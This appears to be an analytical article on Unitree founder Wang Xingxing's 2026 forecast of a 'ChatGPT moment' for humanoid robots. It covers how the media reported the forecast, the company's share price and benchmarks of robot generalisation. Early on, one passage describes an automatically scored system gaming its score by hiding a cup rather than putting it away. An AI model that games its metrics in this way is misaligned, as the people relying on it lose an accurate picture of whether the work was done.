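Unitree's engineers would first set rules and constraints and supply tools and their own experience. A leading general-purpose AI model would then search the internet for recent papers, research results and open-source software, and use them to write code that controls a robot. The code would run first in a simulation, where the system can test it and train with it cheaply, and then on a real robot. AI models and people would score the result, and the programming agent would use their assessment to revise the code and try again.

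Wang gave the human scorers an important role because people can easily tell a good result from a bad one. This is a sensible precaution, because a system that optimises for an automatic score can raise it without doing the job, such as by pushing a cup out of sight rather than putting it away. But human judges slow the loop, and using them more often means less of the work is automated.

He expected the loop to improve with time for several reasons. When general AI models get better, the system that writes the robot's code improves too, without Unitree having to make the advance itself. The loop could also combine simulated, real-world and human data, whereas manual data work is slow, and each additional robot in use would supply more test results. The system would also keep the skills it had learned, so engineers could add a new one every day or month instead of developing skills that then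 go to waste. The loop is partly his answer to the wasted training he had complained about in March.

It is less clear that the loop would solve the problem of the last few centimetres. Simulation is the fast, cheap part of the loop, but it is also where the real world's small errors are easiest to miss. 电子产品世界 commented that however good the simulation, an error of millimetres or centimetres on the real robot can make the task fail. Tests on real robots would expose such errors, but they take time, and the robots need supervision and repair. A growing collection of skills also doesn't amount to generalisation, since a robot with 500 separately trained skills could still fail with an unfamiliar cup. The loop would help more if the AI found better ways to train robots in general, which is possible because it would be reading research and rewriting the training code as well as adding skills.

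Wang said that programming agents already wrote simple deep reinforcement learning algorithms fairly well, but he called the example on his slide the simplest possible one and said that real use would be much more complicated. He spoke of what would happen once the system was running, and China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) also described it as under development. 人民網's *宇樹科技の王興興会長「フィジカルAIロボットの自己進化を推進中」* (2026) makes the system sound more advanced, because in its Japanese translation Wang says that tests on real robots had taken place. Unitree may well have run such tests, but Wang gave no figure for how much faster the loop develops skills or how well the resulting robots cope with new places.

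### "Faster than I estimated"

Wang was more confident that engineers would solve the alignment problem than he was about when the ChatGPT moment would come. In the 网易智能 transcript, he says the problem will 必然 ("certainly" or "inevitably") be solved in the next few years and only needs time. 雷峰网, 电子产品世界 and The Paper also use 必然, while 吴 and colleagues report the much weaker claim that the problem "can" be solved.

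This remark fits the fast case easily and a five-year wait fairly well, but it fits a ten-year wait less well because 几年, "a few years", normally means fewer than ten. The simpler of two possible explanations is that Wang gave a cautious range and then, a minute or two later, spoke more hopefully about the same thing. He may instead have thought that robots would need more time after the alignment problem was solved, perhaps to become quick and reliable enough for the test. However, he had called that problem the biggest obstacle to the ChatGPT moment, and he did not mention another that would take years more.

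He ended even more hopefully, looking back to Unitree's first appearances at the conference in 2017 and 2018 and saying that robots were now evolving much faster. China Science Daily quoted him as saying that future progress would be "a bit faster" than he had estimated. 凤凰网 reported only that it "may" be faster, and CRI's *Chinas Roboterhersteller Unitree rechnet mit schneller Entwicklung der verkörperten Intelligenz* (2026) uses "could" in its German translation.

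Wang's remark that he expected to be surprised by fast progress was about robotics over the next decade, not the 80/80 test. Taken literally, it would imply a shorter forecast than the one he had just given, but he offered no new number. He had underestimated the pace of progress before, when Unitree's robots learned to fight months earlier than he expected. Unitree had gone public the previous day, which gave him an obvious reason to end optimistically. He had less reason to mention ten years at all, so the slow case is the more convincing sign of what he thought possible.

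## How news outlets reported the speech

By the evening of 20 August, news reports had variously given Wang's forecast for the ChatGPT moment as two to three years, as two to ten years, or in full, with both of his cases. The reports used nearly the same numbers, and most of the differences arose because editors kept only one half of the forecast, left out a condition or chose one end of the range for a headline.

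### The reports compared

Several outlets used the text of a Reuters report by Baptista and two colleagues, including The Jerusalem Post in *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots*. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, also covered the speech, but its article is known only through a South Korean report that cites it, Asia Business Daily's *Unitree Chairman* (2026). CNBC's translation of the forecast is known from Fortune, which quoted it the next day. The other outlets in the table are The Next Web, the AI news site Implicator and two Chinese state outlets, China Daily and China Radio International (CRI).

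| Outlet | Date in August | Headline | Timeline in the text | Slow case included? | Stated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, by Baptista | 20 | Robots "poised" for the moment | 2–3 years if optimistic, 5–10 "at the latest" | Yes | Wang's speech |
| The Jerusalem Post | 20 | Industry "edges toward" the moment | Same as Reuters | Yes | Reuters |
| Asia Business Daily | 20 | "Possible Within 2-3 Years" | "As little as" 2–3 years | No | Global Times |
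| China Daily | 20 | Unitree bets on "self-evolving" AI | "Within two to 10 years" | Only as the upper end | Wang's speech |
| The Next Web | 20 | Robots "nearing" the moment | 2–3 years if things go well, 5–10 if not | Yes | "Accounts of his remarks" |
| Fortune | 21 | Robots "still years from" the moment | 2–3 years "at the fastest", 5 or even 10 "at the slowest" | Yes | CNBC |
| CRI | 21 | Unitree expects fast development | None | No | Wang's speech |
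| Implicator | 24 | "10 years away" (page title) | "Up to 10" years | Only as the upper end | Not known |

Fortune also reported why Wang expects a wait. He said the industry is being held back because robots cannot easily adapt to new situations and tasks. The same article gives the full range of his forecast near the top.

### Leaving out part of the forecast

Asia Business Daily reported Wang's condition but not his slow case. Its opening sentence says the breakthrough could come in "as little as" two to three years, and a later passage says this timeline applies "under ideal circumstances". A careful reader would have understood that two to three years was the optimistic estimate, but not how long the breakthrough might take if things went badly. The headline also omits the condition. Either newspaper could have left out the slow case, because the South Korean article is a summary and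 may not include everything the Global Times printed.

CRI quoted Wang at length on this subject but gave no timeline. Its German translation presents his remarks as one continuous passage, which begins with poor generalisation as the main bottleneck and ends with the 80 percent criterion. In the transcript from 网易智能, the forecast comes between those two points. In its place, CRI's version has remarks from the end of the speech, where Wang said progress could be faster than he had originally assumed.

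There is little evidence that the Global Times and CRI left out the timeline because they belong to the Chinese state. China Daily is also state-run, and it printed the figure of ten years within hours of the speech. 吴 and colleagues, writing for a Chinese trade newspaper, included both cases. The timeline was also missing from at least one report with a gloomy subject. *China's Unitree Loses Nearly USD15 Billion in Market Cap* (Liao and Hu, 2026), written for the business news service Yicai, was mainly about the share price. It described the obstacles to large-scale deployment but did not mention how many years Wang expected them to last. None of these outlets explained its choices, and cutting for length would explain all of them.

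### Merging two cases into one range

China Daily had combined the two cases into a single range by 13:15 on the day of the speech. Bloomberg did the same, according to IT之家's *宇树科技上市第二天收跌18.7%，市值较顶峰跌去1670亿元* (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's report in Chinese that afternoon. In that summary, Wang says robots will need two to ten years to handle 80 percent of spoken tasks in unfamiliar places.

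The merged range includes the period between three and five years, which neither of Wang's cases covers. A reader might also treat all eight years in the range as equally likely and give the fast case one chance in eight, but Wang gave no odds.

The loss of the two conditions matters more than the gap. "Two to ten years" sounds like one very uncertain estimate, but Wang gave two narrower estimates, each tied to how quickly the technology improves. Readers with a view about the pace of progress could have used the conditions to choose an estimate.

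According to IT之家's summary, Bloomberg's report also included a forecast that humanoids would enter the "mass market" within ten years if manufacturers solved the problems that limit their usefulness. The ten years in the slow case are instead the wait for the technical breakthrough. If the breakthrough took the full ten years, the mass market would come later still.

Implicator wrote "up to 10" years in its article but "10 years away" in the page title. Someone who saw only the title in search results would have mistaken the longest wait Wang mentioned for the one he expected.

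### How "if fast" became "at the fastest"

In the translation that Fortune credits to CNBC, Wang gives two to three years "at the fastest" and five or even ten "at the slowest". Wang's words were "if fast" and "if slow", so the translation adds a minimum and a maximum that he did not set.

Some Chinese headlines made the same change as the translators. The headline on the 网易智能 transcript has 最快, "at the fastest", where Wang says 快的话, "if fast", in the text, and it gives only the two to three years. The article by 吴 and colleagues includes both conditional cases, but its headline says "at the fastest two or three years". Wang himself had used "at the fastest" in March and July, so editors may have used a phrase they already associated with him. It also takes less space in a headline than explaining both cases.

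The new maximum is the more misleading part. Baptista reported that the leap could come "within five to 10 years at the latest", which implies that even slow progress will bring it by August 2036. The phrase then appeared in articles based on the Reuters report.

One of those articles removed it. *We are marching towards a ChatGPT moment*, published by CTech, the English edition of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, reworked the Reuters text and said that in a "less favorable scenario" the leap could take five to ten years. This is closer to what Wang said than the Reuters wording was. Nothing in the article suggests that CTech had checked the speech, so the improvement was probably luck.

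### One Reuters report under several headlines

Reuters gave its report a hopeful headline and, in a subheading further down, described the software leap as "still a few years away". Outlets that republished the report could keep, change or drop either one.

The Jerusalem Post gave readers three different impressions of the forecast, depending on how far they read. Its headline described the industry as edging toward the moment. The line below said that humanoids were far from mass deployment but could reach a major breakthrough "within two to three years", and it omitted the slow case. A subheading in the middle of the article called the leap "still years away", and the paragraph after it gave both cases.

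The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK's *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment' closer for industry* (2026) has a hopeful headline and no subheadings. TechCentral, a South African technology site, kept "poised" in its headline but replaced Reuters' cautious subheading with "The rise of Unitree". CTech ran a headline about robots "nearing" a breakthrough, with a warning underneath that the technology might still be years from it. All of these pages include both of Wang's cases, so their headlines are not evidence that different reporters heard different forecasts.

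Some of the confusion was already in the Reuters report, which treats one event as two. Reuters wrote that the industry is "nearing" the point at which robots can complete most tasks in unfamiliar places, and separately that "a major leap in robot software" may take two to three years or five to ten. In the transcript, Wang gives those timelines for robots reaching that point, and gives no separate date for a software leap. Reuters readers could reasonably have concluded that the ChatGPT moment was close and that something else was further off. The Next Web kept the division and applied the timeline to "the necessary software breakthroughs".

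The most hopeful line in the Reuters report, "We are marching towards a 'ChatGPT moment' in embodied intelligence", may have come from one of Wang's slides. According to 网易智能, the slide used the word 迈向, which means to stride or move towards something. 网易智能 drew the opposite lesson from it, that robots had still to cross the threshold. Both readings are fair, since the word implies progress towards a point not yet reached, without indicating how far away it is.

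Many outlets used the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'* (Jungco, 2026), published on the technology site eWeek, cites Reuters, The Next Web and the broadcaster CNA. These three sources may well share a single origin. The Next Web relied on unnamed "accounts of his remarks", and its article and the Reuters report both include Wang's quotation about marching, the Galbot founder's forecast and the size of the share-price fall. The shipment figures that Jungco took from CNA are also in the Reuters report. The Next Web's remark that nobody at the conference "appeared to ask" what Unitree would do in the slow case deserves little weight, because the article gives no sign that its writer was there.

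Reuters, citing a Chinese industry body, reported that China delivered more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97 percent of the world total. The Next Web, CTech and eWeek repeated the number, so the four reports share one source and don't confirm each other. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) put worldwide shipments in the same period at about 19,100, also with a Chinese share of just over 97 percent. The two counts may use different definitions of a humanoid or a delivery.

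### The listing of 19 August

Unitree sold about 40.45 million new shares, 10 percent of the company after the sale, at 150.80 yuan each, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Caixin Global's *Chinese Robot-Maker Unitree Soars 629% in Shanghai Debut* (2026) reported that the sale raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $905 million), compared with an initial target of 4.2 billion. The shares opened on 19 August at 1,100 yuan, 629 percent above the offer price, and closed at 845 yuan, 460 percent above it.

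Such a jump is weaker evidence of investors' faith in robots than it seems. In Fortune's *Unitree, famous for its dancing robots, surges by 460%*, Gordon (2026) explained that large first-day gains are common in mainland China because regulators try to keep offer prices low to protect small investors. Only 7.44 percent of Unitree's shares could be traded at first, and the exchange sets no limit on price movements in a new stock's first five days, according to 金融界's *宇树科技上市次日市值蒸发639亿元，王兴兴现身谈"人形机器人产业的下一个十年"* (2026). Huang Lichong, an investment executive quoted there, said that a small supply of shares magnifies price movements but not the value of the business.

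Gordon's article also combines figures from different times of day. It reports a 460 percent rise that lifted Unitree's value to $66 billion, but a 460 percent rise from the offer-price valuation of about $9 billion gives roughly $50 billion. The $66 billion matches the opening price of 1,100 yuan, and the shares had fallen almost a quarter from that price by the close.

Reporters contrasted Wang's forecast with the successful listing. Fortune's headline set the long wait against the soaring stock, and the article said that his statement "seemed to conflict" with investors' enthusiasm. The Next Web observed that chief executives do not usually spend the morning after a successful listing lowering expectations. Neither article could have drawn this contrast if Wang had given the same forecast a month earlier, before the stock soared. Both articles also presented the forecast as longer than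 the previous year's.

Georg Stieler, head of automation at the robotics consultancy Stieler and the only outside expert Reuters quoted on the speech, made the same comparison. He called Wang "notably sober about current capabilities" relative to the excitement around the conference and the listing. Stieler was talking about what robots can do now, and he did not say whether two to three years, or ten, was a sober estimate. Reuters placed his quote directly below the timeline, which may make it seem to cover the forecast as well.

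Xinhua presented the week's listing, conference and robot sports event together as signs of momentum. It did not mention Wang's timeline, but quoted another executive, Xiong Youjun of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, who said the industry was on the "eve of the ChatGPT moment". Xinhua also called the share price's fall from its opening high "a sobering signal".

Reuters reported Wang as saying that Unitree was "lagging behind" in the real-world use of physical AI models. On 25 August, as the company's shares continued to fall, Semafor's *Unitree post-IPO slide ignites bubble concerns* (2026) used the phrase as evidence that he had played down expectations for Unitree. Wang may not have been singling out his own company, however. The remark may be a translation of a sentence in the 网易智能 transcript, in which he says that practical applications of AI in robotics are still relatively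 lacking. He is describing the whole field there, and goes on to introduce Unitree's attempt to address the problem.

### Why some reports gave a fall of 11 percent and others 19

Both figures are for 20 August, and both were correct when reporters took them. The share price moved a great deal during the day.

| Beijing time | Price in yuan | Fall from the first-day close |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 790 | 6.5% |
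| Low point before 09:52 | 700 | 17% |
| 09:52 | about 725 | 14% |
| Reuters text, online by about 12:30 | about 752 | 11% |
| Close | 687 | 18.7% |

The early low comes from 中新经纬's *上市次日，宇树科技盘中跌超17%* (2026), and the 09:52 figure from 杜's *上市第二日，宇树科技一度大跌17%，目前跌幅14%，市值跌破3000亿元* (2026). The two approximate prices are calculated from the percentages. The Jerusalem Post posted the Reuters text at 07:32. If that time is Israeli, it was 12:32 in Beijing, during the Shanghai market's lunch break from 11:30 to 13:00, so the 11 percent figure must date from the morning. RTHK published the same figure at 13:21, more than an hour and a half before the market closed.

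The shares then fell further, but the outlets did not update their articles. The Next Web described "Thursday's 11% fall" as if it were the full day's result, as did eWeek. Fortune, writing on Friday, gave the closing figure, rounded to 19 percent. An article that gives the 11 percent figure therefore probably drew on the Reuters text or a copy of it.

Caixin Global's *Unitree Shares Decline as Founder Flags Limits of Humanoid Robots* (2026) gave a third figure, reporting a 16 percent fall at 15:22, shortly after the market closed. Presumably the reporter had taken the price just before the close. The article also says the shares plunged "after" Wang warned that the robots were not ready for large-scale factory work, wording that suggests the speech caused the fall.

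The timing makes it doubtful that the speech caused the fall in the shares. They opened 6.5 percent down and fell as much as 17 percent in the first 22 minutes of trading. Wang spoke that morning, but to cause this he would have had to speak very early, and traders would have had to react at once. His remarks may have added to the selling later in the day. 金融界 reported that he did not mention the share price in the speech. A week later, analysts cited by Caixin Global (2026) blamed the tiny supply of tradable shares for both the surge and the sell-off.

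Later reports differed again because they measured from different starting points. On 24 August the shares closed at 603.08 yuan. Liao and Hu reported this as a fall of more than 28 percent from the first-day close, while Semafor the next day reported a fall of more than 45 percent from the opening peak. By 9 October the price had fallen to 432 yuan, according to Google Finance's *Yushu Technology Co Ltd*. That was about half the first-day close but nearly three times what the first investors had paid.

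## How well robots handled unfamiliar tasks in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026 a leading robot model often succeeded at more than 90 percent of familiar tasks, but at only 60 to 80 percent of unfamiliar ones. Wang's 80/80 test requires success at 80 percent of tasks, which matches the top of the range for unfamiliar ones. But the company that built the model also chose the tasks, and its main test of new surroundings covered six rooms.

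Researchers also tend to use a slightly different measure from Wang's. Many give partial credit, while he counts completed tasks. Some test robots with new objects in the same room, or on the same tasks in a new room. Depending on these choices, a robot can appear to be past 80 percent or well short of it.

### Three real homes in 2025

In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, published one of the first serious tests of robots in unfamiliar homes. Its VLA, π0.5, controlled wheeled robots with two arms rather than humanoids. Black, Brown and colleagues (*π0.5*, 2025) trained the model on about 400 hours of recordings from such robots in about 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. They then tested the robots in three homes that were not in the training data by having them put dishes in a sink, an item in a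 drawer and laundry in a basket, with about ten attempts at each task. They found that the robots succeeded consistently.

The model was tested on familiar chores in homes that were new to it. This is compatible with Wang's wording, because he specified unfamiliar settings but did not say whether the robot could practise the tasks elsewhere first. However, the tests covered only three chores, a small sample of what a household might ask for.

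The scoring was also more generous than Wang's. In the dishes task, the robot earned one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink. A robot that always put away three dishes and picked up the fourth but dropped it would score seven out of eight, or 88 percent, without ever completing the task. Black and colleagues also excluded attempts they had to cancel because of robot faults or time limits, which a household would count as failures.

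A separate experiment in mock kitchens and bedrooms had more encouraging results. The researchers compared the model, which had trained in 104 other locations, with a version that had also trained on data from the test rooms. The two performed about equally well, so working in a new room made little difference. This is compatible with Wang's claim that success falls sharply when the surroundings change, because he was describing models that had trained intensively in one fixed setting. Training in many homes appears to remove much of that weakness, at least for simple chores.

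Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own summary of the work, reports that the robot succeeded 83 percent of the time with familiar kinds of object and 94 percent of the time with unfamiliar kinds. Novelty is unlikely to have helped, and the two tests were not equally hard. The familiar objects had to go into either a drawer or a sink, while the unfamiliar ones, such as a funnel and safety goggles, only had to go into a drawer.

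Even so, 94 percent is well above Wang's threshold. Moving one object to a drawer is similar to the errands he uses as examples, and a robot could already do it reliably in unfamiliar kitchens sixteen months before his speech in Beijing. Robots might soon be able to pass an 80/80 test made up only of such errands.

The robot's failures partly fit Wang's account of robots going wrong in the last few centimetres. Its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and unfamiliar drawer handles caused trouble. But it also sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away, which is a mistake about what to do next that more accurate movement would not correct.

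### New tasks as well as new rooms

A year later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the company's newer model in six unfamiliar rooms (four kitchens and two bedrooms). The model was given 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill. It did much better than π0.5.

They measured the share of individual instructions that the robot followed correctly, which is easier to score well on than completing whole tasks. If a robot followed 90 percent of instructions and its errors were independent, it would complete only about 53 percent of sequences of six instructions.

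Six rooms are also too few to support a claim about 80 percent of homes. A robot that met the standard in only 60 percent of homes would have about a 23 percent chance of meeting it in at least five rooms out of six. In a test of three homes, like the 2025 study, it would pass in all three about 22 percent of the time. A convincing trial would need dozens of homes, and enough attempts in each to distinguish a 70 percent success rate from an 80 percent one.

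The 60 to 80 percent range comes from the discussion at the end of the paper and covers both tasks the model had not trained on and familiar tasks on a robot that had not performed them before. Wang spoke of a severe drop outside the training setting but gave no figure. The drop in Ai and colleagues' experiments was serious but not a collapse, usually 10 to 30 percentage points or a little more.

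In one particularly well-documented result, the model folded shirts using two heavy industrial arms, although all its laundry training had come from other, mostly much lighter robots. It succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced operators controlling the heavy arms remotely succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. They knew a lighter robot but had never folded a shirt with the heavy one.

If skilled people barely reach 80 percent on their first attempts with an unfamiliar machine, the arms and grippers are probably part of the problem, and a better model might not be enough to pass the 80/80 test. People would improve with practice, though. Wang's test is also easier in one respect, since it requires a new setting but not a new robot body.

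Longer unfamiliar tasks were harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which the company told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used several of these coaching sessions to train the part of the system that plans each step, after which the robot could do the task without help.

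Coaching a robot takes little effort because nobody has to record new movements. But Wang wants a robot to succeed from a plain request in an unfamiliar place, and the first attempt failed by that standard.

The air fryer example also shows how hard it is to establish that a task is unfamiliar. After a long search, the company found two recordings in its training data of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledged that they could not always tell which tasks were new to the model. With this much training data, outside judges would struggle to check Wang's original condition that the objects be new to the robot, unless they brought objects made for the test.

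### Google DeepMind's robots

Google DeepMind's definition of success in unfamiliar conditions is closer to Wang's. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a technical report from October 2025, separates four kinds of generalisation. Three are handling changed lighting or backgrounds, differently worded instructions, and objects that require a different movement. The hardest, "task generalization", is doing a new task in a new environment.

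DeepMind used a benchmark of 230 tasks and three types of robot, including a humanoid called Apollo. It found clear improvements over its earlier models in all four categories, but its main results are progress scores, which give credit for unfinished tasks. During development, DeepMind ran more than 90 percent of its test attempts in simulation. It reserved real robots for the comparisons in the report, and tested competing models on the same robot workstation. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it is quite different from testing a robot in many people's homes.

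In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid's whole body. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that DeepMind's own figures showed the robots were slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. It lists limited generalisation to tasks outside the training data as a known weakness. It also gives success rates for two robots introduced late in the model's training. As engineers added training data for each task, success rose from 6.7 to 53.3 percent on one robot and from 24.4 to 75.6 percent on the other. The starting figures come from conditions closer to Wang's, which allow no time for extra training in the home, although using a new robot body makes the problem harder than his.

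In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the next version on 10 November and emphasised its dexterity, reliability and safety. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and its success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than the earlier model's, depending on the type of task. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes these as laboratory results.

Percentage gains like these show little about how close a robot is to 80 percent, because a doubling could be a rise from 40 to 80 percent or from 10 to 20. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives the actual success rates for three tasks.

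| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

Two of these three rates are still below 80 percent, but the improvement from one model to the next is large and is some of the best evidence for Wang's fast case. However, a model can improve quickly in a laboratory and much more slowly in strangers' homes.

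### Progress scores and finished tasks

Other research from 2026 supports Wang's claim that small changes make robots perform worse. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) compares a model called LingBot-VLA-2.0 with π0.5 on two long tasks, sorting objects into a refrigerator and cleaning a stove. Each model attempted each task 15 times in each condition. Both performed worse when the researchers introduced unfamiliar objects and moved the robot's starting position. These changes are much smaller than a move to a different home.

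*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), which presents a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows the difference between partial progress and success most clearly. For the EBench benchmark, it gives both a success rate and a score that includes partial progress.

| EBench tasks | Model | Success rate | Score with partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top handling | Qwen-RobotManip | 50.0% | 70 |
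| Table-top handling | π0.5 | 12.9% | 32 |
| Long tasks that require moving around | Qwen-RobotManip | 29.9% | 55 |
| Long tasks that require moving around | π0.5 | 18.1% | 39 |

The score is about 20 points or more above the success rate in every row. The Qwen model scored 70 but finished only half of the tasks, so reading the score as a success rate would make the model seem closer to Wang's threshold for tasks than it was. Even on simple picking and placing, it succeeded only 56.5 percent of the time. These success rates are lower than π0.7's 60 to 80 percent, but the tasks were different, so the comparison does not show that the Qwen model is worse.

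In October 2026, *SimVLA* (2026) addressed a harder problem, training a robot in simulated kitchens and then using it in real ones without further training. The researchers made 2,120 attempts with various models in a mock kitchen, a pantry and one real home. Few of these attempts were in the home, where each model had ten tries at putting a mug in a sink and ten at pouring from a bottle into a mug. The main results are again averages of partial progress.

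A newer approach is to let a general-purpose AI model direct the robot. Unitree has also tried this, using OpenAI's GPT-6. *Auriga Technical Report* (November 2026) tests GPT-6 on 50 household tasks in simulated kitchens, with five attempts at each. Of the 250 attempts, 80 are at multi-step tasks that the benchmark classes as unseen.

However, the simulation helps the AI model a lot. The model can read the code that decides whether it has succeeded, and it can see at any moment which of the required conditions it has met. A robot in a real kitchen has to work out for itself whether the cupboard is properly shut. Noticing a failure and trying again can greatly raise success rates, so a high score with this help would be weak evidence of how well the same system would do in a home.

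### Demonstrations, factories and games

Unitree's meeting-room demonstration is weaker evidence than any of these trials, partly because the robot had trained in the same room. Wang said the video was a single uncut take, according to the transcript from 网易智能, but Unitree could still have filmed several attempts and chosen the best. A robot that succeeds half the time needs only two attempts on average to produce a flawless video. Wang gave no success rate, and he said Unitree's robots still had to be retrained for each new task.

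He also showed a robot that took spoken requests. When asked to move a box of medicine, it picked out the blue one on the third shelf, and it correctly counted three boxes. This looks more like the 80/80 test because a person gave an ordinary instruction that the robot had to interpret, but it was one errand in a place Unitree had chosen.

A robot on the exhibition floor at the August 2026 conference failed to fold a shirt. A single attempt is weak evidence of a robot's reliability, whether it succeeds or fails. A model that folds shirts successfully 80 percent of the time still fails one time in five, and a visitor who watched only one attempt could easily see a failure.

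Factory robots have longer track records, but usually in narrower work. DexForce's robots, for example, pack phones. In such a job, the employer can keep the product, packaging and workstation the same and train the robot for exactly those conditions. Success there is commercially useful but requires very little of the generalisation that Wang's test is meant to measure.

In a Mercedes-Benz trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 at plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and arranged them in the order the production line needed. 凤凰网科技 reported a success rate of 96 percent, but noted that DeepMind had not disclosed the number of attempts, how long the task took or the speed of the line. That rate is much higher than the 52 percent for sweeping up rubbish, but it may still be too low for a factory, since a robot that handled 1,000 brackets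 a day would get about 40 wrong.

Speed is another obstacle. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Gao Jiyang gave a higher estimate of 70 to 80 percent at the August conference, though the two may have had different robots and jobs in mind. MERICS also found that most humanoids were working in small trials at a single point in the production process, usually on limited, supporting tasks.

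Sporting results are even harder to interpret. The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games gave remotely operated attempts half credit, which rewarded autonomy without excluding teams that did not have it yet. A remotely operated robot that completed everything could therefore earn as much as an autonomous robot that completed half. Anyone using the results to judge generalisation would need to separate the two groups and find out how much the teams had been able to practise the events.

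### How many humanoids, and for what?

The conference's industry report put China's humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at about twice Xinhua's worldwide count, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026). Morgan Stanley's worldwide estimate of roughly 19,000 is close to Xinhua's.

| Count for January to June 2026 | China | World | China's share |
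|---|---|---|---|
| Conference report | More than 40,000 | About 41,000 (calculated) | 97% |
| Xinhua | About 18,500 (calculated) | About 19,100 | Just over 97% |

China's share is almost the same in both counts, so the gap must come from differences in how Chinese robots were counted, not from one count leaving out foreign manufacturers. One may include wheeled machines with a human-like upper body, or small educational models, that the other leaves out. One may also include all robots that have left the factory, and the other only those that have reached a customer. These are guesses, because none of these sources explains the difference.

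The lower figure is easier to believe given the previous year's output. China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS, or an average of 6,400 every six months. Shipments of 18,500 would be nearly three times that rate, and 40,000 would be more than six times. The larger increase is possible in a young industry, particularly if the count uses a broader definition of a humanoid.

How the robots were used matters more for the ChatGPT moment. Morgan Stanley estimated that about 65 percent went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. Of 19,000 robots, that is more than 12,000, which leaves fewer than 7,000 for all other uses, including factories, warehouses and homes.

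Most of these purchases do not depend on generalisation. A dancing robot can repeat a routine that engineers prepared. A university may buy a humanoid to study why robots cannot yet do household work. Companies that buy robots to collect training data are also trying to solve this problem, and often have people operate the machines. Sales to these customers can therefore rise quickly while robots remain poor at unfamiliar tasks, partly because some buyers want to study or fix that weakness.

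More robots could still help indirectly by producing more data, although Wang's warning in March about poor-quality data applies here too.

A programme launched at the conference might eventually provide better evidence than sales. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, its organisers plan to select 1,000 uses for robots each year from proposals around the world and to offer free trials. If they published how often the robots succeeded before any extra training, the results would cover far more settings than any study so far.

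## Whether the August 2026 forecast agrees with those before and after it

Less than eight weeks after the Beijing speech, Wang gave a shorter timeline. At the opening of the China International Industry Fair in Shanghai on 12 October 2026, he said the tipping point would come fairly soon and, "if fast", possibly even within one or two years. 财联社 quoted his answer at length, and the quotation includes no estimate for slower progress.

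His reason was OpenAI's new GPT-6, which Unitree had tried on various robots and tasks with results he called very good. He expected GPT-7 in 2027 and thought it might lead directly to a breakthrough in embodied intelligence.

China Daily left out the condition "if fast". Its headline had the ChatGPT moment "arriving in 1-2 yrs", though the article kept "could" and "possibly". Securities Times' *王兴兴最新发声：具身智能的技术临界点将在一两年内到来* (2026) had a more definite headline, "will arrive within one or two years", but included the condition in the text.

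In the same answer, Wang said generalisation and efficiency had to improve before factories could use robots on a large scale, and that this was very likely to happen in "the next few years". The 80/80 test measures generalisation, so he gave a short wait for passing the test and a vaguer, probably longer one for a closely related advance.

### Would a better general model fix the last few centimetres?

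The reports of the GPT-6 tests contain no success rates, and they differ on how pleased Wang was. 财联社 quoted him as calling the results 非常不错 ("very good"), while Yicai paraphrased him as saying they were 还不错 ("not bad"). Neither outlet reported the number of attempts or whether the robots were working in unfamiliar rooms.

Wang gave a reason for doubt ten days later, at Unitree's partner conference in Hangzhou. Yicai reported him as saying that large models could plan and navigate but had not solved what happens once a robot touches something. A better planner would therefore improve the part of the job that he considers nearly solved. For example, a robot that chose the right actions 95 percent of the time and handled physical contact successfully 70 percent of the time would finish about 67 percent of its tasks, and perfect planning would raise that only to 70 percent.

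A better general model could still help by detecting a failed grasp and triggering another attempt. If the robot in this example could retry each failed contact once, with the same chance of success, it would finish about 86 percent of its tasks, enough for the 80/80 test without a more accurate hand.

GPT-7 could also help indirectly, by writing the code that trains the robot. This is the self-evolving loop Wang described in August, and by 22 October he was saying that Unitree was gradually putting it in place. GPT-7's code could train a smaller, faster model to move the fingers. But better code cannot make up for a lack of good touch sensors in the hand. Wang's hope for GPT-7 is reasonable, but it depends on another company's unreleased model doing well at something its predecessor had not solved.

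How much the last few millimetres matter also depends on the tasks. On 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Wang said the best models already had fairly high success rates at grasping and carrying, but lower ones at fine work such as taking a phone apart or threading a needle. He also said they were very close to meeting the 80/80 test, according to Yicai's *宇树王兴兴：明年大概率是机器人行业的临界点* (2026). The two statements are much easier to reconcile if the test consists mainly of errands than if it includes a lot of fine work.

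### Later forecasts in October and November

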